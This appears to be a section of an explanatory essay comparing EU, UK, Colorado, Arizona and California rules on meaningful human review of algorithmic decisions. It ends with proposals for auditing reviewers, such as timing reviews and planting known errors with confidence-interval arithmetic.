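The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the companies that develop high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. "Support" could include time, but the Act does not set a minimum.

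Article 14 also requires the design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A developer might try to meet this requirement with an on-screen warning, but warnings worked inconsistently in the tissue-sample experiments. The rule is firmer for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The Patriot shootings showed that the second person helps most if she has other evidence to consult.

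These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those above.

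The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which since February 2025 had required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff using AI had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations must still promote AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a specific level, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. The change may matter less than it seems, because there is little evidence for general literacy courses, and practice with a system's known failures looks more useful. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent and trained, which could include such practice, but it will not apply to most high-risk systems until the end of 2027.

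The AI Act does not apply to military systems, which means it would not cover a Patriot battery or Lavender. It also defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, so a fixed points formula written by officials, like the Polish one, would probably fall outside the Act, however little freedom the formula left staff.

### The UK's version

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform people, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations judging this must consider how far the decision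 was based on profiling.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has long advised that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it against other factors rather than apply it routinely. Automation is now easier to justify openly, so organisations have less reason to pretend that a person is involved, but anyone who contests the result still needs a reviewer who can change it.

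### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets a more detailed test than any of these. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and some other services. If software "materially influences" a decision that goes against someone, that person can ask for meaningful human review.

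The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and training in conducting the review. She must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. Developers must supply the known limitations and instructions for human review. Such information would have helped the Polish counsellors, whose handbook did not cover the formula's weaknesses.

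A rejected applicant gets a human review only by asking for it. If applicants are as reluctant to ask as American insurance customers are to appeal, few decisions will be reviewed. Companies must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the state's rules specify when companies may decline to offer it.

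The Colorado attorney general adopted those rules on 19 November 2026. If software scores, ranks or classifies a person, and the employer reviews the result before or while making the original decision, the rules presume that the software materially influenced that decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes and explains this presumption. The presumption still applies when a hiring manager sees the scores but also interviews every candidate and reads their work samples.

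The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the score. It can also show that she had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do this. A decision that went against the software's output counts as evidence too. According to Staney, the manager in the example can probably rebut the presumption, but one who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot.

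Meeting the time requirement could take many hours of staff time. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer that gets several hundred applications, has an AI tool rank them and mostly interviews the highest scorers. Suppose there are 300 applicants and the manager spends ten minutes on each of the top 20 files. That takes her 3 hours and 20 minutes, while giving everyone ten minutes would take 50 hours. She may examine those 20 candidates carefully, but the ranking alone decides the outcome for the other 280, whose files nobody reads. The employer could keep this process and accept that the law applies, which means notifying applicants, explaining rejections and offering reviews.

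When the attorney general's office asked for comments in August, it was considering two standards. One would have let employers rebut a presumption that the software's output influenced a decision by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026). Recording a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, which had mixed results in experiments. The record would still be useful evidence, because it would show what the decision-maker thought unaided and how often she changed her mind to match the software.

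Business groups objected to the presumption before the attorney general adopted the rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the wording of the statute. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of what the rules would cost. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, argued that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's, which covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

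The complaint about cost is reasonable, since 50 hours of reading is a real expense. But a narrow threshold lets an employer avoid the law by claiming human involvement that nobody checks, which is the problem courts faced with Uber and SCHUFA. Colorado makes the employer prove that involvement, and only the employer has the records needed to do that.

The law covers fewer organisations than its list of services suggests. In October the state's Department of Law wrote that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The Act also generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, a group that includes many hospitals and health insurers. Colorado's rules on time and authority would therefore not cover most of the caseworkers, police officers, nurses and claims reviewers discussed so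 far.

Enforcement is also on hold. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. In late November the rules still needed a formal legal opinion and publication to become final. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation.

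### Arizona and California

Under Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, a medical director must individually review a claim or request for treatment before a health insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds, which would be very hard to reconcile with this requirement. The law may change less at a company like UnitedHealth, which says its physicians already make every denial. Arizona does not specify how long each review should take or restrict the targets insurers set for staff. The law would probably not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state regulation of them.

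California's rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions. They cover employers and other businesses that make significant decisions about Californians without meaningful human involvement. According to Littler Mendelson's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations On Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* (2025), they generally apply only to businesses with revenue above $26.6 million or large amounts of personal data. Human involvement counts as meaningful only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

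If a manager in California does all this, these rules don't apply to the decision. Colorado has no general exemption for human review (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Colorado's Updated AI Law*, 2026), so the same manager's employer would have to comply there unless it could show that the software did not materially influence the decision.

| Rule | Competence | Authority | Time | Status in December 2026 |
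|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Competent to change the decision (guidelines) | Able to change it (guidelines) | No minimum | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Necessary competence and training | Necessary authority; able to override | "Necessary support" | Most high-risk uses from December 2027 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Competent to disagree (guidance) | Able to disagree (guidance) | No minimum | In force |
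| Colorado, review after a rejection | Trained; understands the system's limitations | Able to approve, modify or override | No minimum, but a 45-day deadline | From January 2027; enforcement on hold |
| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Expertise in the subject | Able to conduct own review | "Time reasonably necessary" | From January 2027; enforcement on hold |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director | Independent medical judgement | No minimum | In force |
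| California | Able to interpret the output | Able to change the decision | No minimum | Compliance by January 2027 |

Colorado's 45-day deadline limits how long an applicant waits, but it does not guarantee the reviewer a set amount of time for each case. If requests pile up, the deadline could make her rush.

None of these rules expressly protects a reviewer from punishment for overriding. Colorado's October draft prohibited retaliation by employers, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), but only against applicants and employees who exercise their rights to correct their data or request a review. A case manager under pressure to match an algorithm's predictions could have all the formal authority in the table and still be prevented from overriding them.

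### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that such rules can do harm even when organisations obey them. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some emphasised that staff could depart from the software's advice, and others required meaningful human input. He found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works. When they did cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually did so to express reservations.

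Green says most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, such as catching a system's mistakes. He argues that the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because having a person involved reassures the public while the flaws remain. If something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can blame the front-line employee who approved the result. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green's complaint is that the law helps to create one.

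Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used income data to recover supposed welfare overpayments, fits the first part of this complaint. EDPS reports that employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Since employees were already supposed to check the notices, a rule requiring a person to approve each one would not have helped.

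Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which moves the main safeguard to before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, with evidence that any planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would have to publish this justification and get the public's review and approval before using the algorithm. Green would not abandon human oversight or ban algorithms outright, but he would not allow a system that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a person checking every case.

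One reply is that oversight fails for reasons organisations can fix. EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that suit the role. An employee who wants to meet a volume target, for example, lacks suitable intentions. EDPS agrees with Green that oversight cannot compensate for a defective system, but treats oversight as one of several safeguards worth improving. Its definition of meaningful oversight is stricter than the legal ones because it requires a person's involvement to improve the decisions. A trained reviewer with full authority and plenty of time could satisfy Colorado's definition even if they made decisions worse.

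The evidence on people's ability to oversee algorithms is also more mixed than Green's summary suggests. Allegheny County's call screeners, for example, overrode most of the miscalculated scores they saw. This supports oversight by people who have independent information, but not by reviewers who see only a score. Green's claim that oversight rules create a loophole also looks somewhat weaker since the Uber and SCHUFA judgments, in which courts looked past the nominal human decision. But the drivers and the loan applicant had to sue to get those rulings, and few people do.

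Institutional oversight could become a formality too. An agency that has signed a contract might submit a polished report, and people at a public meeting, like an overloaded caseworker, may lack the expertise or time to question it. An algorithm approved on good evidence can also get worse later, or its reviewers' caseload can double, so approval before use works best if the agency keeps measuring afterwards. Green's demand for evidence still seems right, because an organisation that offers human review as a safeguard should be able to show how many errors its reviewers catch.

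### From legal standards to records

An audit of human oversight can start with the time spent on each case. An average can hide very short reviews, so the auditor should count how many acceptances took less time than the file takes to read. If careful staff need six minutes for a typical file and 70% of acceptances took under one, most of the accepted cases got no real review. Logging whether the reviewer opened anything besides the score also helps. Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open without reading it, so the auditor should occasionally ask them what was in it.

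The auditor should then compare the same reviewers' override rates on busy and quiet days. A lower rate on busy days suggests that reviewers are short of time, unless those days also bring easier cases. Comparisons between reviewers work best where the office assigns cases at random. If one reviewer then overrides 1% of recommendations and another 15%, they cannot both be responding mainly to the algorithm's errors, because they get a similar mix of cases. The gap does not show which of them is right, and treating the average as a target would discourage the one who is right.

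Reviewers should have to justify acceptances as thoroughly as rejections, at least for a random sample of acceptances. A reviewer who overrides three recommendations a day could explain three randomly chosen acceptances on the same form. At two minutes each, this would take six minutes a day. Reviewers would then no longer have to explain themselves only when they disagree, and the organisation would learn whether they accept recommendations because they checked the income record or because the score was low.

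Protection from reprisal is harder to measure. A written promise not to punish honest overrides is a start, but an auditor should also read the performance targets and compare the appraisals, pay and discipline of people who override often with those of people who rarely do. The federal court in the UnitedHealth case ordered the company to hand over records of this kind. A difference alone doesn't prove reprisal, because someone who overrides carelessly may deserve a poor appraisal. The auditor learns more by comparing how people are treated after a wrong override with how they are treated after an equally harmful wrong acceptance. Anonymous interviews can reveal instructions that managers give only orally.

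### Forty planted errors

These records show whether reviewers worked in conditions that allowed them to catch errors, but not whether they caught any. An organisation can test that by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, much as airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. The planted cases should resemble mistakes the system has actually made, including some in which it failed to flag a problem. The organisation must also make sure that reviewers' decisions on planted cases don't affect anybody, for example by using closed cases whose correct outcome is known.

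Suppose an office plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 8. The detection rate is 8/40, or 20%. With so few cases the true rate could be quite different, and the Wilson formula, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.20, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 10.5% to 34.8%. The office can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss most errors of this kind, since even the upper end is well below half, but it cannot tell whether they catch one in ten or one in three. If it had planted 200 errors and caught 40, the interval would run from 15% to 26%.

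Small samples are even worse for measuring improvement. If the office cut its caseloads, planted another 40 errors and caught 16, its measured detection rate would have doubled, but the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 40 percentage points.

The results also reveal very little about individual reviewers. If ten reviewers are given four planted errors each, and each reviewer catches 20% on average, each has a 41% chance of catching none. About four of the ten would therefore be expected to miss all their errors by chance. An office that disciplined them would be punishing bad luck, and would teach the others to reject anything suspicious. The results are better used to judge working conditions. The interval is also too narrow if a few reviewers handled most of the planted cases, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

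The office must also count how often reviewers reject recommendations that it knows are right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of wrong recommendations and reject 5% of right ones, in an office where 10% of recommendations are wrong. Among 1,000 cases, they would correct 20 errors and introduce 45, raising the total from 100 to 125.

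If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, reviewers would have to reject no more than 20 of the 900 right recommendations, or 2.2%, to break even. Showing that they stay within this limit takes a larger sample than detecting errors does. Even if they rejected no right recommendations, the office would need to test them on about 135 to be 95% confident that their true rejection rate was below 2.2%.

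Planting errors also risks making reviewers distrust the system, as Bainbridge warned, but the planted errors can be a small share of cases. Ten reviewers who each decide 60 cases a day decide 12,000 in 20 working days, so 40 planted errors would be one case in 300. At that rate, the office could plant 200 errors in five months.

### Which measures have been tested

Researchers have studied something close to each of these measures, but mostly in laboratories or for other purposes.

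| Measure | Closest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | A timer led people to follow more bad advice in one of two puzzle experiments | Whether extra minutes at work make overrides more accurate |
| Override rate by workload | Ancker and colleagues found no link between clinicians' workload and overriding of drug alerts | Whether the measure identifies offices with poor review |
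| Planted errors | Researchers routinely use them to measure detection in experiments | Whether regular planting at work improves detection or damages trust |
| Equal justification | People accountable for accuracy made fewer errors in a simulated flight task | Whether explaining acceptances helps under a real caseload |
| Protection from reprisal | Mock jurors blamed a radiologist more for overriding a correct AI | Whether protection leads to more corrective overrides |

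Planting errors is the best-supported way to assess oversight, because it shows how many errors reviewers catch and the arithmetic is well understood. Whether it also improves oversight is unproven, as it is for the other measures. An agency could test several measures at once by introducing them in randomly chosen offices and comparing detection rates there with those elsewhere.

Organisations have reasons both to collect this evidence and to avoid it. An employer in Colorado will need records of time and independent review to rebut the presumption. But if a company tests its reviewers and finds that they catch only 20% of errors, a court might order it to hand over the result, so some companies may prefer not to test. Green's proposal would deal with this for public agencies by barring them from using an algorithm without evidence that their oversight works. For private companies, regulators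 could require the test, or promise lighter penalties to those that run it and act on the result.
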